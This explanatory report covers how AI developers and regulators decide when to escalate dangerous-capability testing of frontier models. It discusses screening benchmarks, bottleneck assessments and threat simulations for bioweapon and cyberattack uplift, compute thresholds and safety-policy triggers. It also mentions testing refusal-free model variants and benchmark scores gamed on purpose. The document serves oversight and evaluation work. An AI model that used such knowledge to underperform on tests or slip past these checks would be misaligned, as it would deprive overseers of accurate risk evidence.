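# When to Test an AI Model More Deeply: Escalation Criteria and Priorities Across Harm Domains

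## Why AI models are tested in stages

Companies that build large AI models test them for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. These tests vary widely in the time and labor they require. A benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that a program can score, gives a result within days and needs few people. An exercise in which virologists or professional hackers probe the model can take weeks. A trial that compares volunteers working with the model against volunteers working without it usually takes even longer, because someone must recruit the volunteers, supervise them and wait for them to finish.

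Models also keep changing while they are being tested. Developers save many snapshots of a model during training, adjust the final one before launch, and often give it new tools afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, cautioned in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that methods for applying a test result from one snapshot to a later one are not yet reliable. A test that starts on an early snapshot may therefore describe a model that nobody intends to release. Developers respond by running cheap tests on many models and saving the expensive ones for the few that give cause for concern, an approach that depends on how well they pick those few.

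### The basic terms

A harm domain is a class of severe harm that evaluators assess separately. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the nonprofit evaluator METR compared the published policies of twelve companies and found that the three most common domains were biological weapons, cyberattack and automated AI research.

Within a domain, evaluators begin with a screening evaluation, a cheap and mostly automated test that helps them decide whether the model needs a deep evaluation. Deep evaluations are slow and rely on experts. Examples include red-teaming (specialists deliberately misuse the model), a human trial, or the simulation of a whole attack. Moving a model from screening to deep evaluation is called escalation. A trigger is a condition, stated in advance, that requires a further evaluation once a model meets it. Many triggers are test scores, while others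 are amounts of training computation or time since the last test.

A capability threshold describes an ability that would make a model pose severe risk without added safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a typical one, for AI systems that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. A test score can't directly show whether a model has reached this threshold, because the threshold concerns what people could do with the model's help, and a benchmark measures only which answers the model got right. Developers therefore set an alert threshold, which is a score below the one at which they would expect the dangerous ability, and begin deeper evaluation when a model reaches it. The distance between the two scores is the safety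 margin. It has to allow for measurement error and later progress, since users often find ways to get more out of a model months after its release.

Evaluators try to anticipate those users through elicitation, which means using prompting, tools and further training to bring out the most a model can do in a test. A careless test of a strong model can give the same low score as a thorough test of a weak one, so elicitation matters most when the result is reassuring. A low score is rule-out evidence if it shows that the model lacks an ability the harm requires. A high score proves much less, because an attacker with a capable model still needs materials, money and patience. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than with ordinary resources such as a search engine. It is more closely tied to the harm, but evaluators need human subjects to measure it directly.

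Developers describe their testing in two kinds of document. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a particular model, including the model's safety test results.

### Three kinds of assessment

The Frontier Model Forum grouped its members' testing practices into relative capability, bottleneck and threat simulation assessments. Because the Forum is the companies' own association, its account is a good guide to their methods but not evidence of how closely any one company follows them.

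A relative capability assessment compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model whose risk the developer has already judged. In biology, evaluators might use LAB-Bench, a set of practical research tasks, or WMDP, whose questions serve as a proxy for knowledge that a weapon maker would want. The new model can pass if it scores consistently below a model that the developer judged safe without special safeguards. It can also pass if it scores about the same as a model that particular safeguards made safe, provided the developer applies the same safeguards to it. The assessment takes days and is often the only testing that models well behind the leading ones receive.

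The comparison is valid only if both models had an equal chance to show their abilities. Evaluators need to prompt them in the same way, check that the test questions did not leak into the training data, and find out whether a low score means the model could not answer or refused to. The benchmark must also be hard enough to separate the models, which it cannot do if both score nearly full marks. Even then, the comparison misses new types of ability. If a model gains a skill that could help with hands-on laboratory work, experts may have to judge whether it changes the risk, even if the old benchmark scores have barely changed.

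Whether a higher score leads to further testing depends on how close the model is to the capability threshold. If it is far below, developers can tolerate a modest gain, since even a large measurement error would leave the model well short of danger. If it is close, a small gain may matter, and the model goes on to a bottleneck assessment. Many developers also commit in advance to a fuller assessment after a set jump in performance or a set period of time in any case. The Frontier Model Forum adds that developers may lean towards including too many models, because they consider missing a danger worse than running an unneeded test.

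A bottleneck assessment tests whether a model can help a novice past the hardest parts of making a weapon. Making one takes a series of steps, and experts can often identify those where past attempts have failed. If the model cannot get a novice past one of these bottlenecks, the attack should still fail, however good the model is at everything else. Evaluators need a list of bottlenecks from the experts, a test for each, and a human baseline, such as trained virologists' scores on the same questions about failed experiments. The result is a judgement on each bottleneck. Some developers keep a version of the model with reduced refusals for these tests, because they assume a determined attacker could get round the refusals.

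Testing can start with automated screening, move to manual tests and finish with deep evaluation by expert reviewers. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that this takes from a few days to a couple of weeks for a model near a threshold, and longer if the first findings need further investigation.

All of this depends on whether the experts picked the right bottlenecks. A model may fail to invent new biological threats but still help with a weapon in a way nobody tested. An attacker may also combine two models, each of which gets past the bottleneck that stops the other. If a single model gets past every bottleneck the experts can name, the developer can add safeguards as a precaution or move on to a threat simulation.

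In a threat simulation assessment, evaluators act out a large part of an attack from start to finish, with harmless substitutes for anything dangerous. For biology, novices might attempt a sequence of laboratory steps, with one group using the model and another using only standard online resources. For cyberattacks, evaluators might give the model a test environment and see whether it finds and exploits unknown flaws without human help. Both kinds of test measure uplift or a success rate without assuming which step is hardest. Evaluators can then combine that figure with estimates of how many people might attempt such an attack, how likely they are to try, and how often they would succeed outside the laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that there is no agreed method for this calculation.

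The forum does not say how long such studies take, but calls them "extremely resource intensive". It suggests that developers may do better to run them periodically, to gauge the risk from current models in general, than before each release. A simulation can also show which score on a bottleneck test corresponds to success in a realistic setting. Developers can then use the results of a single trial to correct the cut-offs on many less intensive tests, which helps justify the resources it requires.

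Threat simulations can understate or overstate the risk. A small trial may miss a real effect because of statistical noise. A trial can also overstate the risk because the organisers give volunteers a laboratory, the materials and a clear goal, all of which an attacker would have to find alone. Threat simulation is the last stage of testing, so the developer uses a worrying result to estimate the risk and judge whether its proposed safeguards would be enough.

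Developers do not always follow this sequence. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they often run different assessments in parallel or go back and forth between them, and the line between a bottleneck assessment and a threat simulation is not always clear. A developer may run a human trial early to check whether it assumed the right bottlenecks. Escalation also does not always delay a release. Some companies install safeguards meant to be adequate for any plausible test result, and continue testing while a limited group uses the model.

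### One model through all three stages

Suppose a developer has trained a model called Heron. Its predecessor went on sale a year ago without special biological safeguards, after full testing. (Heron and all the figures that follow are fictitious.)

Heron scores 61% on a benchmark of biology research tasks, above the developer's alert threshold of 55%. Its predecessor scored 48%. After two days of automated testing, the evaluators know only that they can't rely on the predecessor's clean record to judge Heron safe, so they escalate to deeper testing.

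Biologists had earlier named two bottlenecks for novices: specialised knowledge that few people outside the field have, and the skill of working out why a laboratory procedure has failed. The evaluators give search tools to a version of Heron that does not refuse requests, and set it the same questions as a panel of specialists. Heron outscores the specialists on specialised knowledge. It also scores 43% on failed procedures, compared with their average of 40%, so after twelve days neither of the named bottlenecks remains. If Heron had scored 15% on failed procedures, that bottleneck would have remained and the evaluators could have stopped there.

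The developer now builds filters against dangerous biology requests and commissions a trial of the unfiltered model. Eighty novices attempt a harmless sequence of laboratory tasks, half with the internet alone and half with Heron as well. Four people (10%) finish with the internet alone and nine (22.5%) finish with Heron, an uplift of 12.5 percentage points. With groups of forty, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 points to +28, so Heron may have made no difference or may have more than tripled a novice's chances of finishing. At the same success rates, the developer would have needed about 65 people in each group for the interval to exclude zero.

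So the slowest and most expensive of the three tests has produced a number that someone still has to interpret and weigh against the bottleneck results, which clearly indicated danger but measured only parts of the task.

### Where staged testing came from

Before 2023, evaluations of AI models mostly covered issues such as bias, truthfulness and offensive language. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) proposed also testing for abilities that could kill tens of thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It listed nine such abilities, including cyberattack, weapons acquisition, deception and the ability of a model to spread copies of itself. The paper distinguished automated tests, which save time and money, from tests that need people to judge the model's answers or talk with it. It also called for tests across a wide range of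 difficulty, so that evaluators could track a model's progress toward a dangerous level of ability.

ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, had already tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-copying abilities before their wider release. The team, which was renamed METR in December 2023, also proposed tying test results to consequences. Under the approach described in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a developer declares what level of capability its present protections can handle. If a model exceeds that level, the developer stops deploying it or stops building stronger ones until the protections catch up. METR acknowledged that such a policy needs tests that reliably catch early warning signs without frequent false alarms, and thought it "not assured" that anyone could build them.

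Anthropic (2023) had put the first policy of this kind into effect a week earlier, on September 19, with advice from ARC Evals. The company sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It placed its current model at level 2 and committed to testing future ones periodically for warning signs of level 3. A model belonged at level 3 if elicitation techniques costing less than 1% of its total training cost could bring out the dangerous ability. Any model that reached that level would have to pass intensive expert red-teaming before deployment.

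Other developers followed. By METR's count, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, four more joined later, and twelve had published one by December 2025. Nine of those twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds. A California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they define and assess such thresholds.

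Not all the frameworks have become more exact over time. In the version of its policy that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in great detail in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It now asks for a strong argument that the risk is low, and it publishes its reasoning in periodic Risk Reports. This lets evaluators adopt better tests as they appear, but it gives outsiders fewer fixed commitments against which to check the company's conduct.

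### Who does the testing

Developers test their own models, which Shevlane and colleagues considered irreplaceable because a company's staff know how it built the model and have the fullest access to it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most leading developers have separate teams for building and testing models, and may hire outside specialists for the harder assessments. Government bodies and independent groups such as METR form a further layer. The forum drew on the UK AI Security Institute's published lessons from evaluating leading models and on guidance about misuse from what was then the U.S. AI Safety Institute.

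The tests outsiders can run depend on the access the developer gives them. With a paying customer's online access, an outside group can run benchmarks and do some red-teaming. It needs the developer's cooperation to test a version that does not refuse requests, or to train the model further in search of hidden abilities. Outsiders can therefore repeat a company's screening more easily than its deep evaluations, which depend more on expert judgement and would benefit more from a second opinion.

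## Which models are tested, and when they are tested again

Lawmakers and developers use simple conditions, called entry filters, to decide which models need a screening evaluation. They also need a rule for when to test again as the developer improves a model or trains a successor.

### Training compute as an entry filter

Laws usually use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to define which models they cover. For a typical language model, engineers estimate it by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Developers choose both figures before training starts, so they can tell months ahead whether a model will cross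 a legal threshold.

That example falls just above the threshold of 10²⁵ operations in the European Union's AI Act. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model above the threshold carries systemic risk, the Act's term for risk large enough to affect the EU as a whole. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce the risks it finds. The developer can argue to the Commission that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on duties of its own if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

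SB 53, the California law that requires developers to publish safety frameworks, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) after the original run. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish a framework. If training compute at the leading developers grows fivefold a year, their largest models will reach California's threshold about 17 months after reaching the EU's.

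Neither number comes from evidence that models become dangerous at that size. In 2023, 10²⁵ operations was roughly the scale of the largest models then in use. Both numbers also suit general language models better than specialised ones. A model trained on DNA or protein sequences may need far less computation and still help a biologist design something harmful. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with this by setting a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for models in general and one a thousand times lower, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

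### Entry conditions for a developer behind the frontier

A company that is willing to run a few cheap tests can use conditions more closely tied to dangerous abilities. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy, with blanks to fill in, for developers whose models are well behind the leading ones. A company that adopts it treats its model as safe from catastrophic risk as long as three conditions hold:

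- The model scores below a chosen line on every one of a set of general benchmarks, which cover question answering, mathematics and programming.
- The model scores below a chosen line on every one of a set of low-cost benchmarks for dangerous abilities, which cover chemical and biological weapons, cyberattack and automated AI research.
- The developer has not specially trained the model on chemical or biological data.

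If any of these fails, the company has to begin more intensive evaluations and adopt security and safeguards that match the results. A model that is poor at mathematics and programming would still get fuller testing if it had one high score in biology. Each benchmark the company adds gives the model another chance to cross a line, so false alarms become more likely. METR accepts this because it regards simple benchmarks as only a rough proxy for dangerous abilities and wants the lines set cautiously.

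The condition about training data exists because a dangerous model could score poorly on the tests. A model built to work with protein sequences may do badly on general knowledge questions, and even on multiple-choice questions about laboratory procedure, but be very good at the task a weapon maker wants it for. The company can check this condition from its own training records without running any tests.

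METR, for example, suggests thresholds somewhat below the best scores of early 2024. More models cross a fixed threshold every year as cheap models improve, and if a company adopted the early-2024 thresholds in late 2026, most reasonably capable new models would probably cross them. The company can change the thresholds, but a committee has to approve the change at least two weeks before it takes effect, and the company has to publish it. This makes it harder to raise a threshold quietly just before a model crosses it.

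The company also estimates when it will lose its exemption. It measures how benchmark scores rise with training compute, forecasts how much more compute would push its models past a threshold, and discusses the forecast with an outside auditor every three to six months. When a model crosses a threshold, the responsible team notifies the chief executive, the auditor and the rest of the company, and the stricter measures begin at once. Compute helps predict test results, although the conditions include no compute figure.

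In the full process, evaluators look for evidence that the model lacks dangerous abilities. They have to test it using the methods an attacker who had stolen it might try, such as fine-tuning it on harmful tasks or running several copies together. Sometimes it is enough to compare the model with one that has already gone through the process. If evaluators cannot rule out a dangerous ability, the company must put safeguards in place or halt development and deployment.

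The company repeats the process at least once every six months, and also for any model with at least four times the effective compute of the last model that went through it. It may not start training to scale up a leading model until a third party has approved its written argument that the next step will not take the model past a capability threshold without the necessary safeguards.

The draft's list of models that must go through the full process includes those that cross a benchmark line and those that meet the fourfold rule, but omits those specially trained on biological data. Such models trigger the stricter measures, and the six-monthly round would eventually cover them, but it would be better for a company using the template to add them to the list.

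### Fourfold growth and the calendar

METR's fourfold and six-month rules match the ones Anthropic used between October 2024 and February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contains the fullest account of how they worked.

Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. Under Anthropic's definition, it has risen by a factor of K if a new pretrained model does as well on relevant tasks as a baseline model would have done with K times the training compute. Suppose the developer of Heron, the fictitious model from the earlier example, trains a successor with twice as many operations, using a method that needs half as many operations for the same result. The successor has four times Heron's effective compute, but a regulator who counted operations would see only a doubling.

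Anthropic planned to track this figure by scoring models during training on data relevant to its capability thresholds, such as coding and science. Its trigger was therefore a kind of test score expressed in units of compute. Anthropic called the measurement an open research question and reserved the right to replace it.

Under version 2.2, Anthropic first did a preliminary assessment of new models and, where needed, existing ones. A model then needed comprehensive testing if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to receive it, meaning either a fourfold rise in effective compute on automated tests or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could also order comprehensive testing at any time. Other models needed no further testing. Anthropic aimed to finish comprehensive testing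 and decide what to do within about a month.

The choice of baseline can determine whether a developer ever has to repeat comprehensive testing. Suppose a developer fully tests one model, then releases a series of models, each with 30% more effective compute than the one before. If each is compared with the last fully tested model, the fifth release has 3.7 times as much effective compute and the sixth has 4.8 times as much, so the sixth passes the fourfold threshold and needs testing. If each is compared only with its immediate predecessor, the increase is always 30%, and the developer could go on indefinitely without another comprehensive test.

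Effective compute, as Anthropic defined it, described the pretrained model, before the developer adapted it for use, while the six-month rule covered later improvements from better prompts, new tools and further fine-tuning. Anthropic used calendar time for these improvements because it had no good way to measure them. A calendar rule works if improvements arrive at a steady rate, but a single new technique can produce six months' worth of improvement in one month.

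The original limit in 2023 was three months. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic reported that it had finished its most recent evaluations three days late. It said the delay had given its teams time to improve their elicitation, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds in its changelog that the three-month cycle had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones and better methods. Anthropic is explaining why it relaxed a deadline it had just missed, but the trade-off is real, since a low score means little without careful elicitation.

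At the same time, Anthropic also dropped the sixfold safety margin in effective compute that its first policy had called for. The margin was meant to let a model's effective compute grow fourfold before its next test without reaching the dangerous level. Anthropic found that its evaluations in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish that margin, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence, so it relied on observation and rough forecasts instead. It kept the fourfold rule for another 16 months, but without the margin that had justified testing at that interval.

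### How much can change between tests

How long effective compute takes to grow fourfold depends on the pace of progress. If training compute grows fivefold and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. A fourfold rise then takes ln 4 ÷ ln 15 = 0.51 years, or about six months. At that pace, Anthropic's two rules would trigger a new test at about the same time. A rule that counted only training operations would trigger one after about ten months.

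Other developers initially set different multiples of effective compute. In December 2023, OpenAI planned to run its evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test every time effective compute rose sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

| Developer | Early multiple of effective compute | Time to reach it at fifteenfold growth a year | Early calendar rule |
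|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2× | 3 months | none |
| Anthropic | 4× | 6 months | 3 months |
| Google DeepMind | 6× | 8 months | 3 months |

At this pace, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would both have tested every three months under the calendar rules, about as often as OpenAI, even though the companies' multiples look very different. This is partly why Anthropic's later change of interval mattered. It doubled the time a model could go without a comprehensive test, although the fourfold multiple stayed the same.

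Task length is another measure of how much a model might gain between tests six months apart. Evaluators often describe AI agents by the length of task they can complete, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. If that length doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or 2.8, in six months. An agent that could complete a two-hour task at one test could complete a task of more than five and a half hours at the next. If the tests were three months apart, the length would grow by a factor of 1.7. If the doubling time fell to two months, the length would grow eightfold in six months.

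There is some evidence that the pace has changed in this way, at least at one company. METR spent eleven weeks in 2026 investigating Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The scores come from an index of general ability that can't be converted directly into effective compute. But if growth in effective compute sped up by the same factor, a fourfold rise would take a little over three months instead of six, and a six-month calendar rule would lag well behind it.

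OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since moved away from fixed multiples. Under the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI assesses every frontier model it plans to release, along with important new agent systems, including some that only its own staff use. It also reassesses an existing model if a change in how people can use it, such as letting customers fine-tune it, means the earlier findings may no longer apply. Google DeepMind's wording in February 2025 was looser. It intended to test its most powerful models regularly, as well as any model that might show an exceptional jump in ability. Rules like these can cover a new tool or a change in access, which a compute multiple would miss. But "regularly" is too vague for an outsider to check, whereas an outsider could in principle check whether a company had tested at every sixfold rise.

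### Anthropic's move from test dates to report dates

Anthropic made a similar change in February 2026, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* dropped the fourfold rule and the six-month testing rule. The company instead committed to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and to publish additional analysis when certain models appeared between reports. These commitments set deadlines for publishing assessments but do not specify which tests the company must run to produce them. Anthropic does promise to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations.

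Under version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, each Risk Report describes Anthropic's models as of a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. The report must cover every model publicly available on that date. It must also cover models that only Anthropic's staff use, if the company has determined that they could pose risks from misalignment (pursuing goals their developers did not intend) or automated research that significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes any internal model used for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

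A public model released the day after a coverage date could wait about seven months to appear in a regular report: up to 30 days until the current report comes out, and up to six months until the next. The off-cycle rules are meant to catch the models for which that would be too long. Anthropic must publish an analysis of an individual model in two cases:

- It publicly deploys a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analyzed in public.
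- It determines that an internal model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of every model it has publicly analyzed. It then has 30 days to publish.

Under the original February wording, whether a public model qualified depended on how it compared with those in the most recent Risk Report. The comparison now also includes models covered in a system card or another public document, which saves Anthropic from repeating an analysis it has already published. This should not let small improvements escape scrutiny, because new models are compared only with models for which Anthropic has published an analysis.

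The rule for internal models has also become narrower. In version 3.0, it covered significant added risk under any of the policy's capability thresholds, including those for chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 mentions only misalignment and automated research. If an internal model became much better only at helping with biological weapons, the 30-day rule would no longer require a public analysis. Anthropic may have reasoned that few people can misuse a model the public cannot access, although a thief or a malicious employee still could.

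The word "significantly" has no numerical threshold, and the 30 days start when Anthropic reaches its determination rather than when staff start using the model. The company therefore has some control over when the 30 days begin. A later section covers the incentives this creates.

A developer can train new models before an outside review of its earlier ones is published, as Anthropic did in the second half of 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered several models, including an unreleased one called Model 2. On November 5, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished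 training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October, so the last two were finished before the review was published.

A few days later Anthropic announced a different kind of trigger. Its threshold for automated research can be met if the company observes or expects the rate of AI progress to double, provided that automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 filing in which Anthropic stated that it had met this threshold. The company based the finding on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before, it had published a system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged that this model had not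 met the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain.

The statements are compatible, because one concerns a company's research and the other a single model. Version 3.4 requires a heavily redacted Risk Report to go to an outside reviewer if it covers a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one that crosses the automated research threshold. If the company has crossed the threshold but no particular model has, it is unclear from the wording whether this requirement applies.

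### Trigger points in the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers models with systemic risk, and signing it is voluntary. A company that signs agrees to run frequent light checks and full assessments at set moments.

The light checks can be simple automated evaluations, and they do not have to meet the standards the Code sets for full evaluations. Each company sets its own trigger points for the light checks and explains its choice in its safety framework. The Code suggests basing them on elapsed time, training compute, stage of development, who has access to the model, how much computation it uses to answer, or what it can do in the world, such as browse the internet or run programs. The list is much longer than the one Anthropic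 used in 2025, and it includes several changes that can make a model more dangerous without further training. If a light check, monitoring after release or an incident raises concern, the company has to assess the model more widely or more deeply.

The company must complete the full assessment before it places the model on the EU market. It identifies possible risks, analyzes them with thorough evaluations, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. The company then sends the results to the EU's AI Office in a Model Report.

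A company can have lighter duties for a model that resembles one it has already judged safe. This reference model must have gone through the full process with acceptable results, and the company must know its design and safeguards well. The new model must score no higher than the reference on suitable light benchmarks, beyond a negligible margin of error. The company must also have no reason to foresee new ways for the new model to cause harm, or to think that a difference in design makes it riskier. If these conditions are met, the company doesn't need independent outside evaluators for the risk in question. This comparison, called a relative capability assessment, helps decide how much further testing a model needs, but it too can miss a new kind of ability.

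A company has to update a Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. Those grounds can include:

- a material change in the model's abilities, for instance through further training, new tools or more computation at the time of use;
- a material change in how people use the model or which products contain it;
- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one;
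- new findings which suggest that the original evaluations were inaccurate, or better methods of evaluation.

If the company plans the change itself, such as adding a tool, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the report if nothing about the model has changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model on every risk.

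These grounds are close to the real reasons a test result goes out of date, but they only work if someone notices the change. A developer knows when it adds a tool to its own product, but it may not know when a customer connects the model to a laboratory robot, or when an outside programmer finds a way to make several copies work together. The six-monthly report is a useful backup because it does not depend on anyone noticing a change.

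Because the full assessment is tied to market release, a company may use a powerful model internally for months with only the light checks. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law requiring companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Regulators could block either step if they judged the risk unacceptable. METR's template already calls for a developer to make a similar argument before scaling up. Before training, no finished model exists to test, so evaluators would have to rely on forecasts from earlier models, which Anthropic found it could not make with confidence.

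### What compute leaves out

Training compute was a reasonable guide to ability while developers improved models mainly by making them larger. Much of the recent improvement has come instead from letting a model reason at length before it answers, giving it search engines and software tools, and building programs that break a task into steps and check the results. In June 2026, Goemans and colleagues described gains from inference (the computation a model uses when it answers), tools and other sources outside the base model.

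These gains can be large compared with the thresholds for re-testing. Both METR's template and Anthropic's version 2.2 cite a 2023 paper by Davidson and colleagues. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* surveyed techniques such as fine-tuning, tool use and better prompting, and estimated that most improved benchmark results by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would. The fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. A single technique could therefore improve a model more than the fourfold increase that called for a new test, and a developer could apply it to a model that had just passed one.

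Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, which came out several months earlier. OpenAI had instead concentrated on further training of a smaller base model. GPT-5 was still more capable on most tasks. If evaluators had waited for training compute to rise, they would have had no reason to test it. GPT-5 very probably did exceed the EU's entry filter of 10²⁵ operations, but it is less clear that it exceeded California's threshold of 10²⁶.

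METR's findings at Anthropic support the same conclusion. According to The Indian Express, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in progress since October 2025, and as of October 2026 it attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. Progress nearly doubled in speed, but a rule based on the number of operations would not have detected the change.

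This evidence is a strong argument against using raw compute to trigger re-tests, but a weaker one against using effective compute, which is meant to include better algorithms. If AI tools help Anthropic's researchers find a more efficient way to train, the resulting model should perform better in training and its effective compute should rise. Effective compute misses improvements made after pretraining, which the calendar rule was supposed to cover. A developer could capture more of these improvements by measuring the finished model with its tools and its full allowance of reasoning time, but that would be a screening evaluation, and the developer would no longer need to convert the score into compute.

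Compute is easier to defend as a first filter. In 2024, AI governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that regulators should use it to find models that deserve a closer look, not to measure how dangerous a model is. The developer can calculate it before training begins, while there is still time to arrange tests and safeguards, and a regulator can check it against records of the computers used. Developers are also unlikely to cut compute just to stay under a threshold, because their models would normally perform worse, whereas they could fail a benchmark on purpose while giving up little. A high threshold also exempts universities and small companies that could not afford the tests.

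For a first filter, missing a dangerous model is a worse error than flagging a harmless one. The developer of a harmless model that exceeds 10²⁵ operations pays for some unnecessary tests and can argue for an exemption, but a dangerous model below the threshold may not be tested at all. This is most likely to happen with a small model that a developer has trained on the answers of a much larger one, a technique known as distillation. Such a model can acquire much of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the computation. METR's benchmark conditions could catch it within days, provided that the developer runs the tests.

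## Test scores that call for deeper evaluation

After running a screening evaluation, a developer has to decide which scores are high enough to justify weeks of expert testing. No benchmark comes with this cutoff, called the alert threshold, so the developer has to set it, starting from a description of the danger.

### From a described danger to a number

Ideally, the developer would start by setting an acceptable level of risk. Aviation regulators do this when they set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but they have accident records and well-understood failures to work from. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that AI developers mostly describe an ability instead because they can't yet estimate the risk reliably. An ability is also easier to measure than a risk and more closely tied to harm than training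 compute is.

The description has to specify who gets the help and what they could then do. In the policies that METR compared, the Emirati company G42 refers to a person with only introductory biology experience, while Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors". Microsoft rates a model medium if it gives a PhD-level expert some assistance with a known weapon, and critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person. A developer worried about novices needs to test for expertise that novices lack, while one worried about experts needs to test for something experts can't already do.

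The next step is to find a task that the harm requires. Under METR's template for developers behind the frontier, a task qualifies if an AI that cannot do it very likely lacks the dangerous ability. The task can be harmless and much easier than the attack. Someone trying to grow a dangerous virus will need to find out why some experiments fail, so a model that cannot explain why an ordinary laboratory procedure failed is unlikely to get a novice through the whole process.

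A score on that task means little without a reference score. In biology, the Frontier Model Forum describes expert performance as a natural threshold. If a novice using the model does much worse than an expert on the key technical tasks, evaluators can take this as evidence that the bottleneck remains. The Forum points out that this assumes the risk becomes unacceptable only near expert level. That assumption may be wrong, because a model somewhat worse than a virologist could still be dangerous. Anyone can consult the model as often as they like, and few novices know a virologist who would help them build a weapon.

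The reference can also be a model whose risk the developer has already judged. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company requires its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations involving tools on models at least as capable as Sol, one of its earlier models. This comparison is quick to apply, but it carries over any mistake the company made in judging the earlier model's risk.

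The developer then subtracts a safety margin. METR proposes that developers publish two scores for each dangerous ability. A "hazardous capability indicator" is the developer's best estimate of how a model with the ability would score, and an "early warning threshold" is a score below which the developer is confident that a model lacks the ability. The safety margin is the gap between the two scores.

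Finally, the developer states what happens when a model reaches the score. Most policies call for more testing, and safeguards follow only if the deeper tests confirm the danger. METR's template is stricter, because crossing a benchmark threshold also triggers security and safeguard requirements. A developer can set a low alert threshold if reaching it means only a few weeks of testing, but staff have a strong reason to argue for a higher one if development would have to halt.

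### An example with laboratory protocols

METR's template includes ProtocolQA, a benchmark from LAB-Bench. Each multiple-choice question presents a laboratory protocol that contains an error, and the model has to pick the change that would fix it. The capability threshold here is the ability to help someone without expertise develop, acquire or use a chemical or biological weapon, and the required task is finding out why a procedure failed.

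METR lists reference scores of 79% for human experts, 73.1% for OpenAI's o1-preview and 57.4% for its GPT-4o. Both model scores are based on the most common answer over 32 attempts, so a company would have to score its own model the same way for a fair comparison. The version of o1-preview tested had safeguards in place, and refusals may have lowered its score.

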